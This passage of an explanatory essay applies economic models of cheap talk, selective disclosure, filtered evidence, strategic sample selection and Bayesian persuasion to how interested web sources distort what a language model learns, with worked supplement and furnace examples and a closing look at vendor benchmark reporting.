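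Independence is a strong condition for web text. If readers think that higher doses of a supplement work better, its manufacturer has a reason to overstate the dose of the active ingredient, because doing so exaggerates the benefit. A developer can trust an interested source on a side issue, such as the dose, only if readers wouldn't use that issue to judge the main one.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their algorithms on four real datasets, including census and loan records, with simple classifiers and small neural networks. Across different levels of bias, a user who sent the strategic dataset did better on average than one the learner ignored, though in some settings the strategic user did better in only half the trials. When random noise disturbed the learning, the results were mixed, and on the census data the user usually did worse. The experiments used models with at most 6,443 parameters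 and measured the user's satisfaction, so they don't show how accurate a language model would become by reasoning in this way.

### Assumptions that fail on the web

The model has one sender, while a web corpus has millions, and their claims can confirm or contradict each other. Several senders can sometimes reveal more than any of them would alone, but they can also imitate each other.

In the model, the receiver knows the sender's bias. A developer can at least guess the direction of the bias on a tourist board's own website. But a reader who is taken in by a disguised site, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, will assume a bias of zero. The size of the bias matters even when the sender is open about its identity, because the tourist board's words are informative at a bias of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

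Both sides are also assumed to know the prior. But for many subjects, most of the records a developer could use to estimate it come from the same interested sources. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a real learner may know the prior only partly, and that users may disagree about how the learner works.

Some of the model's assumptions fit web text quite well. Most web writers know the facts before they decide what to write, and they haven't committed to any reporting rule. On many subjects they can lie with little penalty, though where lying is penalized, a claim can be more informative than it is in the model. The qualitative lessons about vagueness and babbling probably apply to the web too, but nobody could calculate the number of intervals for a real website.

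### People tell more truth than they should

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer showed the sender a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender told the receiver a number, true or false, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known amount d. No two students played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

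As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as d grew, but they stayed more informative than in any equilibrium. With d = 2, the correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.73, when it should have been at most 0.5. With d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, so the correlation should have been zero, but it was 0.39.

The receivers didn't benefit from this honesty. With d = 4 they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have earned 71.6 in expectation. They trusted the messages too much, especially the high numbers.

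Yet the messages did contain usable information. When senders said "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, because many senders with a 1 asked for the number they wanted. The secret number averaged 3.25 when the message was "5" and just under 6 when it was "9". The frequencies that Cai and Wang report imply that a receiver who gave the best reply to each message would have earned about 77 points. This is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the receiver knew the frequencies in advance, but it shows that a reader who knows how a group of senders behaves can beat both a naive reader and one who assumes that the senders are fully strategic.

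Cai and Wang explain the pattern by differences in how far people think ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe whatever they hear. More sophisticated senders exploit those receivers by naming the number they want, and still more sophisticated receivers subtract d from the number they hear. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated type in the same series.

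A developer shouldn't count on such honesty to last. Cai and Wang saw no clear change in behaviour over 31 rounds, but Minozzi and Woon (*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, 2016) found that when two senders competed for the receiver's attention, they exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. The web is more like competing senders with private motives than isolated pairs of students, and professional marketers have far longer to learn than either group had.

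### Language models as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave the sender's role to eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each time, the model saw a random number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The researchers used five levels of bias and collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests. They measured how informative the messages were on a scale from 0, when the message is unrelated to the number, to 1, when it identifies the number to within a twentieth of the range.

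| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact reports | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

The models revealed so much because they typically reported the true number plus their bias. When the bias b was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise the payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

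A sender's best reply to a naive reader is to state the number plus the bias, because the reader then forms the estimate the sender wants. The more sophisticated students in Cai and Wang's experiment did the same. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Even the naive reader does better against these models than a rational reader does in equilibrium. With b = 0.12, the naive reader is off by 0.12 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.014, while the rational reader's squared error averages 0.035 when the sender uses two intervals.

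The models' openness doesn't show that they can't act strategically. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The researchers then told the models a number of intervals that the bias made impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash disregarded that number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, while the other models hardly ever did. This suggests that Gemini was doing more than following the hint, though the formula for the intervals is well known and it could have learned it in training.

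The experiment also doesn't show that the models would stay open if vagueness benefited them. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it had already learned to correct for the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, switching to intervals only makes the sender worse off. With b = 0.12, the sender's average loss would rise from 0.014 to 0.050. People reading a model's advertising copy haven't learned to correct for that model's exaggeration, so an inflated number can persuade them.

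Language models can also play the receiver. *Verification Required* (2026) ran a persuasion game with a Grok model as sender and a GPT model as receiver, under rules that made the sender's messages more or less credible. The receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic as credibility weakened. It was right to adjust in that direction, but a reader can be too pessimistic. For example, "superb" from a board with a bias of 0.1 should be read as 0.65, and a visitor who assumed the worst would be further from the truth, on average, than one who had never read the page.

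## True evidence with the rest left out

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost, counting purchase price and fuel. Suppose the salesman would lose his licence for showing a false figure, so every number on the chart is right. The customer then has better evidence than a visitor who reads that a beach is "superb". But the salesman chose which chart to show, and he may have another, perhaps on repairs, that favours a different model.

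### Why silence can reveal everything

Suppose an independent laboratory gives every furnace an efficiency score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. Each seller holds the certificate for his furnace and can show it or hide it, but can't alter it. Buyers pay more for a furnace if they expect a higher score.

If every seller hid his certificate, buyers would expect the average score, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, the hidden scores are 1, 2 and 3, so buyers expect a 2 from a silent seller. The seller with a 3 then gains by showing his certificate. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 shows his too. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 1, so he gains nothing by hiding it.

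Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it is the main result of the 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Buyers learn every score even though no law requires disclosure and every seller would like to seem better than he is. In cheap talk, a sender with a large enough bias conveys nothing, but here the size of the bias doesn't matter because buyers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

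The argument holds only if sellers can't forge certificates, showing one is free, buyers know every seller has one, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller doesn't show his. The sellers must also all want to push buyers in the same direction, or "the worst" has no clear meaning.

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives an example in which this last condition fails. A centrist politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy would be better for the country, and can reveal which it is or say nothing. If the voter knew, she would elect the challenger from that side. If she thought the two equally likely, she would re-elect the centrist, so he prefers to say nothing in either case. In one equilibrium the voter always learns the truth, but this requires her to treat silence as near-certain evidence for one side. She has no reason to do that, since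 the politician has the same motive for silence whichever policy is better. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules out such interpretations, and the only equilibrium that passes it is the one in which he stays silent.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

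In the supplement example, the manufacturer's silence is weaker evidence against the supplement when a test is less likely to exist. Suppose a conclusive test exists with probability 0.5, whether or not the supplement works, and the manufacturer publishes the result if it is favourable and withholds it otherwise. If the supplement works, the manufacturer is silent only when there is no test, so the probability of silence is 0.5. If it doesn't work, the manufacturer is always silent. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 0.5, and the probability that the supplement works falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. If a test exists with probability 0.9, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 0.04.

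In general, if a test exists with probability p, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 − p. Silence doesn't change what the model should do about this claim, because the model wouldn't have asserted it anyway. But if p is 0.5, silence would lower the probability of another claim from 0.6 to 0.43, and the model should then stop asserting it. To interpret silence, a reader has to know how often manufacturers test products of this kind, which is a fact about the industry.

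When results come in degrees, senders hide only the worse ones. Let furnace scores be anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let each seller have a certificate with probability p. If buyers expect a score of t from a silent seller, sellers with scores below t will hide them. The silent group then consists of sellers without a certificate, whose average is 1/2, and sellers who are hiding one, whose average is t/2. Buyers are right about the silent group if

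t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which gives t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). With p = 0.5, t is 0.41, and since all scores are equally likely, 41% of sellers with a certificate hide it. With p = 0.9 the figure is 24%. Even when 99% of sellers have a certificate, 9% of those who have one still hide it.

Later events can expose a sender who was hiding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers may release information after investors learn bad news from elsewhere, to show that things aren't as bad as investors fear. For example, a seller with a score of 0.35 hides his certificate when buyers estimate silent sellers at 0.41. If a magazine then criticises the whole brand and buyers lower that estimate to 0.3, he will show the certificate, and its date may reveal that he had it all along.

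Senders also withhold evidence because publishing it is expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these reasons in one model. Each sender has a private cost of disclosure, and discloses if the value of the evidence minus that cost is at least the value receivers assume for silent senders. If the cost is always zero, senders disclose everything, as with the furnace certificates. If it is sometimes zero and sometimes infinite, the model becomes Dye's, because having no evidence is like having evidence that is impossible to publish.

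The cost of disclosure can also be negative, for example when a company risks a penalty for keeping quiet. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that a substantial share of the forecasts were bad news, a result that the classical models without random costs rule out. It is therefore wrong to assume that every sender publishes only favourable results. If half of all manufacturers published every test they had, silence at p = 0.9 would lower the supplement's probability to about 0.07 rather than 0.04.

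### Readers are too lenient towards silence

Unravelling also depends on readers being sceptical about what they aren't shown. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown unless they got repeated feedback.

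Receivers' leniency toward silent senders encourages concealment. Jin and colleagues found that how much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and that these expectations were accurate on average. In the furnace market, suppose every seller has a certificate with a score, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers assume that a silent seller's furnace is average. Every seller with a score below 0.5 then hides it, so the furnaces buyers expect to score 0.5 actually average 0.25.

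An ordinary language model may make the same mistake, though this is inferred from how training works, not measured. Unpublished tests are not among the documents a model learns to predict, so nothing in training directly corrects a model that ignores what a text leaves out. The people in the experiment, by contrast, did better when they got repeated feedback.

### One favourable result out of many

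So far each sender has had at most one piece of evidence. A sender with several pieces can show some and hide the rest, and the reader has to work out what the selection means. *Filtered Evidence*, a topic page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an example that is well known on the forum. A coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds of a bias towards heads, which makes them 8 to 1. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves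 the odds, so they end up at 1 to 16. The same true report is therefore strong evidence for either bias, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

In the second case the listener can reconstruct the missing flips, because she knows that there were ten and that the speaker reported every head. A sender who shows only one favourable result gives away much less. Suppose a manufacturer has n independent test results and publishes one favourable result if it has any. Let g be the chance that a single test is favourable if the claim is true, and b the chance if it is false. All n tests are unfavourable with probability (1 − g)ⁿ if the claim is true, so the manufacturer has at least one favourable result to show with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies with b if the claim is false, and the likelihood ratio of the published result is

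[1 − (1 − g)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]

In the supplement example, g is 0.9, b is 0.1 and the claim starts at 0.3.

| Number of tests | Likelihood ratio of one favourable result | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.30 |

The model should assert the claim if the manufacturer ran five tests but not if it ran six. With 50 tests, a useless supplement is almost as likely as a good one to get at least one favourable result, so the published result is almost no evidence that the supplement works.

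A reader rarely knows n. Suppose the manufacturer is equally likely to have run one test or ten. To find the likelihood ratio, the reader averages the probability of seeing a favourable result over the two cases, once for a supplement that works and once for a useless one, and divides the first average by the second. This gives 0.95/0.376, or about 2.5. Averaging the two likelihood ratios instead would give about 5.3, which is wrong. The correct figure is much closer to the ratio for ten tests because most useless supplements with a favourable result were tested ten times.

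### When selection helps the reader

A published result can still be informative when many others are hidden. In *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) study a professor who wants the head of the department to interview a job candidate. The professor knows all the candidate's papers, but the head has time to read only a few. The head announces which selections of papers will earn an interview. The professor can't forge papers, so he picks the real ones most likely to get the candidate an interview under that policy.

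Suppose each candidate has 50 papers and the head reads one. Each paper is either strong or ordinary, and she grants an interview if the one she reads is strong. The table shows the chance that each kind of candidate gets an interview. The last two columns assume that half the candidates are good, and compare the professor's choice of paper with a random one.

| Share of strong papers, good and weak candidates | Good candidates accepted | Weak candidates accepted | Right decisions, chosen paper | Right decisions, random paper |
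|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.5% | 92% | 22% | 85% | 52% |
| 95% and 5% | almost 100% | 92% | 54% | 95% |

When strong papers are rare, the professor's selection helps the head. A random paper would nearly always be ordinary, even from a good candidate, so she would learn little from it. The professor searches all 50 and usually finds a strong paper if the candidate is good, but not if the candidate is weak. When strong papers are more common, even a weak candidate will almost certainly have one, so the head learns almost nothing from the professor's selection, though she would have learned something from a random paper.

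Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy for the second case. The head can add a requirement that has nothing to do with quality, such as that the 42nd letter of the paper must be a vowel. Suppose she picks a feature that one paper in twenty has by chance, and accepts only a strong paper with that feature. A good candidate has 2.4 such papers on average and a weak candidate 0.125. The chance of having at least one is

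1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91

for the good candidate and

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.12

for the weak one. The head is now right about 90% of the time, compared with 54% without the requirement. It works by shrinking the pool from 50 papers to the two or three that have the feature.

The remedy has a limit even when the pool is enormous. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best trade-off then depends only on r, the highest likelihood ratio that any single sample can have. If the head accepts good candidates with probability P and weak ones with probability Q, the best policies satisfy

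1 − P = (1 − Q)ʳ

Here r is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a head willing to accept 15% of weak candidates can accept about 95% of good ones. Average differences between good and weak candidates don't enter the formula. This suggests that a reader facing a sender with a huge store of evidence should look for results that would hardly ever occur if the claim were false.

The professor must know the requirement before choosing a paper, but the candidate mustn't know it before writing the papers, so Zhang and colleagues suggest setting it close to the decision. An AI shopping assistant could set such a requirement for a seller, for example by asking for the test report on a batch it picks at random. A developer who gathers web pages can't, because senders have already chosen what to publish. If a manufacturer has put one favourable report out of 50 online, the developer learns nothing more about the product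 by checking whether that report has some random feature.

### Judging the samples together

If the head reads only one paper, or all of them, her best policy is to calculate the likelihood ratio of what she reads and accept if it is above a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy can fail when she reads several papers but not all.

Suppose a manufacturer runs three tests on a product and must submit two of the results. Each test gives an A, a B or an F. A good product gets an A 90% of the time and a B 10% of the time. A bad product gets an A 10% of the time, a B 10% and an F 80%. An A is good evidence because it is nine times as likely from a good product as from a bad one, while a B is neutral because it is equally likely from either. A buyer who wants to accept every good product should accept two As or two Bs but reject an A and a B, even though scoring the results separately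 would rank an A and a B above two Bs.

A good product gets only As and Bs, so at least two of its three results must match, and its maker can always submit a matching pair. Rejecting mixed pairs therefore excludes some bad products without excluding any good ones. A bad product gets at least two As or Bs 10.4% of the time, but a matching pair of them only 5.6% of the time.

Judging samples together also helps when a source can be bad in more than one way. In another of their examples, the good type produces two kinds of sample equally often, one bad type produces the first kind 99% of the time, and another produces the second kind 99% of the time. The three types could be a fair reviewer, a paid promoter who praises almost everything and a rival who pans almost everything. Each has ten reviews and submits two. If the reader asks for one favourable and one unfavourable review, the fair reviewer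 can supply them 99.8% of the time, and each of the others can do so less than 10% of the time. A reader who asked for two favourable reviews would almost always accept the promoter.

Asking for more samples also reduces errors. When the pool is very large and the sender submits m samples, Zhang and colleagues give a policy whose chance of error is at most exp(−½(1 − 1/√r)²m). For r = 19, the bound is about 5% with ten samples and 0.3% with twenty. The policy is again to ask for samples so unusual that a good source will have more than m of them and a bad source fewer.

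All these results assume that the reader knows how often good and bad sources produce each kind of sample. In the worked examples, she also knows the size of the pool. A developer may be able to estimate both for published drug trials, but probably not for anonymous reviews.

### Selection from a continuous range

Many results are numbers rather than simply favourable or unfavourable. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether a reader learns more from one random number or from the highest of several. In their medical example, a researcher who wants a treatment approved gives it to the healthiest of k patients, and a regulator sees how that patient fares. The regulator knows k and the usual spread of health among untreated patients, so she can allow for how much healthier than average the chosen patient is likely to be. How much she learns about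 the treatment then depends on how unpredictable that patient's health is.

If patients' health follows a normal distribution, the head start becomes more predictable as k grows. The standard deviation of the healthiest patient's health is 1 for k = 1, 0.59 for k = 10 and 0.43 for k = 100. The regulator therefore learns more from the healthiest patient than from a random one, and Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large k, she learns the truth exactly. If health follows an exponential distribution, in which a few patients are far healthier than the rest, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.28 as k grows, and selection makes her worse off.

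The Gumbel distribution falls between these cases. Selection raises the result by a fixed amount, log k, and leaves its spread unchanged, so the regulator can subtract that amount and be as well informed as without selection. The researcher gains nothing by searching for a healthy patient, but one who didn't search would look worse than those who did, a situation Di Tillio and colleagues call a rat race.

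These results also depend on the regulator knowing k. If she can't tell whether the patient was the best of ten or the best of eleven, she doesn't know how much to subtract. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this uncertainty harms her even in the Gumbel case, where neither amount of selection would harm her if she knew it. A corpus policy that required each report to state how many results its author chose from would make the report more useful, provided the author couldn't lie about the number.

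The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, a summary of this research, describes an examiner who can either ask random questions or let the candidate pick from a larger batch. Letting the candidate pick can be the better test. By the same logic, a developer shouldn't assume that a company's best result is less informative than a typical one. How informative it is depends on how good the best result could have been by luck alone, given the number of attempts.

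### How to discount without dismissing

Yudkowsky warns readers against using selective disclosure as an all-purpose excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. In his example, a clever salesman who may say only true things wants to convince a buyer that a box contains a diamond. The salesman mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If the buyer already knows the other signs on the box, she has no reason to suspect that he is hiding any, so she should give the stamp its full weight as evidence. She should discount it if she is new to the subject and has heard only one side.

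In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer's probability should rise with each good sign the salesman lists, because each one shows that he has at least that many. It should fall sharply when he stops, because she then learns that he has no more. A manufacturer's page is a finished list, so on this view a page with two favourable trials is evidence against the product if companies with good products can usually list ten.

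The buyer needs a model of how the salesman selects his evidence, which can be harder to build than a model of the box. The listener in the coin example had only two rules to consider, but a real publisher could follow any number of rules, and might change its rule after guessing what readers expect. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* presents a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment itself. He connects it with research on logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to statements that logic already settles but the reasoner hasn't yet worked out. The formulas above avoid such problems by assuming a short list of possible states and a sender with a simple rule. They are a good guide to the direction of a correction but are less reliable about its size.

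### Stories that pass from one teller to the next

Web pages often repeat evidence that their authors found elsewhere, so more than one person may have selected what to include. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a long chain of people. Each person makes one observation, may also receive evidence from the person before, and chooses what to pass on. Nobody can invent evidence, but everyone wants the next person to be optimistic. For example, parents who want their children to study might pass on stories in which hard work paid off.

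In Dye's model, senders conceal less when they are more likely to have evidence. Antić and Pei find that when people pass evidence along a chain, more reliable transmission leads them to conceal more. As the chance that a message gets through approaches one, they conceal everything except the most favourable kind of evidence. This holds for equilibria in which people become more optimistic when a stronger piece of evidence replaces a weaker one, or in which each person passes on all evidence above some cutoff.

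If communication rarely fails, many people have made observations since the last break in the chain, and most of their bad news never reaches the listener. Each good story that survives implies another stretch of time in which people dropped the bad ones. A mildly good story can therefore lower the listener's opinion, and only the best stories make up for the bad news they imply.

The model is about generations of people, but it suggests that preserving old pages perfectly wouldn't by itself make a corpus more balanced. If each author copies only the most favourable parts of earlier pages, a reader can end up with a long and accurate record of exceptional cases.

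### Pages that are missing for other reasons

A missing page is weaker evidence of concealment on the web than in any of these models, because a crawler may be unable to read a published page. A newspaper may put its articles behind a paywall to earn subscriptions, or ban AI crawlers because it wants AI companies to pay. Neither decision is evidence of whether a particular article was favourable to a particular product.

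In the language of Bertomeu and colleagues, these publishers have a high cost of disclosure to crawlers, which has the same effect as lowering p in Dye's model. Suppose tests exist for 90% of supplements, but 70% of those tests are in journals that crawlers can't read. Then only 27% of supplements have a test that could appear in the corpus. If manufacturers suppress unfavourable tests as before, a missing test lowers the probability that the supplement works from 0.3 to only 0.24, compared with 0.04 if crawlers could read every journal.

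Blocked pages also make it easier for senders to hide evidence deliberately. In the furnace market, where p was 0.9, sellers hid 24% of their certificates. If outside obstacles lowered p to 0.27, sellers would hide 46% of the certificates they were able to show, because buyers would have more reason to think that a silent seller had nothing it could show.

The missing pages can also make false claims seem more likely to be true. Suppose a newspaper would expose a useless supplement 60% of the time and would never attack one that works. If the model could read the newspaper, finding no criticism would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4 = 2.5 in favor of the supplement working. That would raise the probability that it works from 0.3 to 0.52, enough for the model to assert the claim. But suppose there is a 71% chance that the newspaper blocks the crawler, which is BuzzStream's figure for major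 news sites. Criticism of a useless supplement would then reach the corpus only 17% of the time, so the ratio would be about 1.2 and the probability would rise only to 0.34. A naive reader that treats the corpus as complete will still assert the claim, because it assumes that the newspaper published no criticism when the crawler may have been blocked.

The developer has information about missing evidence that the trained model lacks. A site's robots.txt file lists the parts of the site that the owner wants crawlers to stay out of, and crawlers that obey it can record each refusal. These records let the developer distinguish a site that refused crawlers from one that was open but had nothing on the subject. A ban on the whole site excludes favourable and unfavourable pages alike, and is probably a business decision. If a company admits crawlers to its press releases but bans them from its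 safety notices, it looks much more like a seller hiding a certificate that shows a low score.

Retrieval can fill some of these gaps, since a site owner may block a company's training crawler but allow its search crawler. When a user asks about the supplement, the system can search for the missing criticism. If it finds that the relevant newspapers are open to search and have published no criticism, it can give that absence full weight as evidence, because blocked crawlers no longer explain it.

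## Tests designed to persuade

A sender who selects evidence chooses among results that already exist, like the professor who picks a candidate's best paper. A manufacturer planning a trial of its supplement can decide which results are possible, by setting an easy or demanding pass mark and by choosing a strong or weak competitor for comparison. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the manufacturer must publish the result, but it can still get a rational language model to assert its claims twice as often as they are true.

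### The manufacturer's best test

The supplement claim again has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, and the manufacturer wants the model to assert it as often as possible. A test with two possible results is fully described by the chance of a favourable result if the supplement works and the chance of one if it doesn't.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the test design that is best for a prosecutor facing a judge with the same prior and threshold. In the supplement example, that test always gives a favourable result if the supplement works, and gives one with probability 3/7 if it doesn't. A manufacturer could get close to this by setting a pass mark that every effective supplement reaches and that three in seven useless ones reach by luck.

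| Test | Favourable if it works | Favourable if it doesn't | Posterior after a favourable result | Claim asserted | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0% | 30% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 30% | 0% |
| Disinterested laboratory's | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 34% | 10% |
| Manufacturer's best | 100% | 43% | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |

Of 100 supplements, 30 work. Those 30 pass the manufacturer's test, and so do another 30 that are useless. The model asserts that all 60 work, so half of its assertions are wrong. With no test, it would have asserted nothing and missed the 30 that work. It makes 30 mistakes either way, so the test does not make it more accurate.

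The model's inference is correct. At a posterior of exactly 0.5, asserting the claim is as good as staying silent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. The manufacturer hardly needs this assumption. If 42% of useless supplements passed, the posterior would be just above 0.5 and the model would assert the claim 59.4% of the time.

An unfavourable result proves that the supplement is useless, since the manufacturer has no reason to design a test that an effective supplement might fail. A favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the lowest that justifies asserting the claim. If the ratio were higher, the manufacturer could let more useless supplements pass and still persuade the model.

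### Why the limit is 60%

A rational reader's posteriors must average to the prior, because a reader who expected a test to raise their belief on average would already have grounds to hold the higher belief. With the manufacturer's best test, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

This condition limits how often any test can get the model to assert the claim. If the model asserts it in a share x of cases, its posterior is at least 0.5 in each of them, so its average posterior is at least 0.5x. That average has to be 0.3, so x can't be more than 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the receiver is rational, the sender could not gain more from any other form of communication, such as cheap talk or selective disclosure.

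They also prove the converse: for any set of posteriors that average to the prior, some test produces them. The chance of a given result in a given state is

(posterior of the state after that result × overall chance of the result) / prior of the state

For a favourable result and a useless supplement, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. The manufacturer can therefore choose the posteriors it wants and calculate the test design that produces them.

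To find the best posteriors, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. In the example, the payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 at 0.5 and above. A test with two results corresponds to two points on this curve, and its average payoff lies on the straight line between them, directly above the prior. The *concave envelope* is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the payoff curve. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get from any test. In the example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

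If the prior were 0.6, the payoff would already be 1 and no test could raise it, so the manufacturer would have no reason to run one. A sender whose payoff curve bends upwards throughout does best with a test that reveals everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician, who then sets a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the one that is best for society and a more extreme one. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals the whole truth if the policy best for society has more than half the weight, and with no study if it has less.

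A slanted study is never the best choice in that example, but industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the studies' audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort the results, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The supplement test illustrates the last possibility. It is slanted, yet it persuades a rational reader because the reader faces a yes-or-no choice. A slant in published studies therefore does not by itself show that anyone broke a commitment.

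### What a reader should make of the result

A model that knows the test's design doesn't need to discount the result further for the manufacturer's motive, because the 43% already accounts for everything the manufacturer did to get a favourable result. But a web page may say only that the supplement "passed a clinical trial". A naive reader who assumes that useless products pass 10% of the time, as they do at the disinterested laboratory, arrives at a posterior of 0.79 when it should be 0.5.

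If the page doesn't describe the test's design, the sender's motive is a clue to it. A manufacturer that knows its audience will make a favourable result just convincing enough for that audience, which may be easier to convince than a language model should be. Suppose shoppers buy the supplement once they think it has a 0.4 chance of working. The best test for selling to them lets 64% of useless supplements pass, and a favourable result gives a posterior of 0.4. A model with a threshold of 0.5 should then stay silent, even though the result convinces shoppers.

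Independent evidence can make the manufacturer's test useful. Suppose the model also has a result from the disinterested laboratory, which is right 90% of the time. The model is wrong in 10% of cases using the laboratory's result alone, but in only 6% using both results, because the manufacturer's test identifies 40 of the 70 useless supplements with certainty.

That gain disappears if the manufacturer expects the laboratory to report a result and redesigns its test. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, its best test now moves the posterior to 0.9 a quarter of the time and to 0.1 otherwise. At 0.9 the model asserts the claim even if the laboratory disagrees, and at 0.1 it does so only if the laboratory agrees. The model therefore asserts 38.5% of claims, compared with 34% if the manufacturer had published nothing. Although the new test is far more informative than the old one, the model is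 wrong in 10% of cases, the same as with the laboratory's result alone.

A reader does better if it can commit to a standard before the sender designs the test. Suppose a developer announces that its model will assert a claim only at a posterior of 0.75 or more. The manufacturer's best test then lets only one in seven useless supplements pass. The model asserts 40% of claims and is wrong in 10% of cases instead of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver with complete power to commit could demand full revelation by threatening to take the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remains. But this works only if the manufacturer believes the announcement, and it may not, because a developer who sees a result that raises the posterior only to 0.6 will be tempted to make an exception.

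### A vendor's benchmark and a registered trial

An AI company that tests its own model chooses the questions, the scoring and the rival models. If it publicly committed to these choices and then reported every score, readers could interpret the scores as they would the manufacturer's result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a case in which readers lacked this information. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores the reverse. A company could truthfully report an 80 on each benchmark, even though neither version scored 80 on both.

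When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it cited the model's score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that it and the research group Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Secret funding doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, so the paper's claim that such conduct invalidates the very idea of evaluation is too strong as a verdict on the score. But a high score is weaker evidence of ability if a company might have seen the questions, and readers didn't know to consider this.

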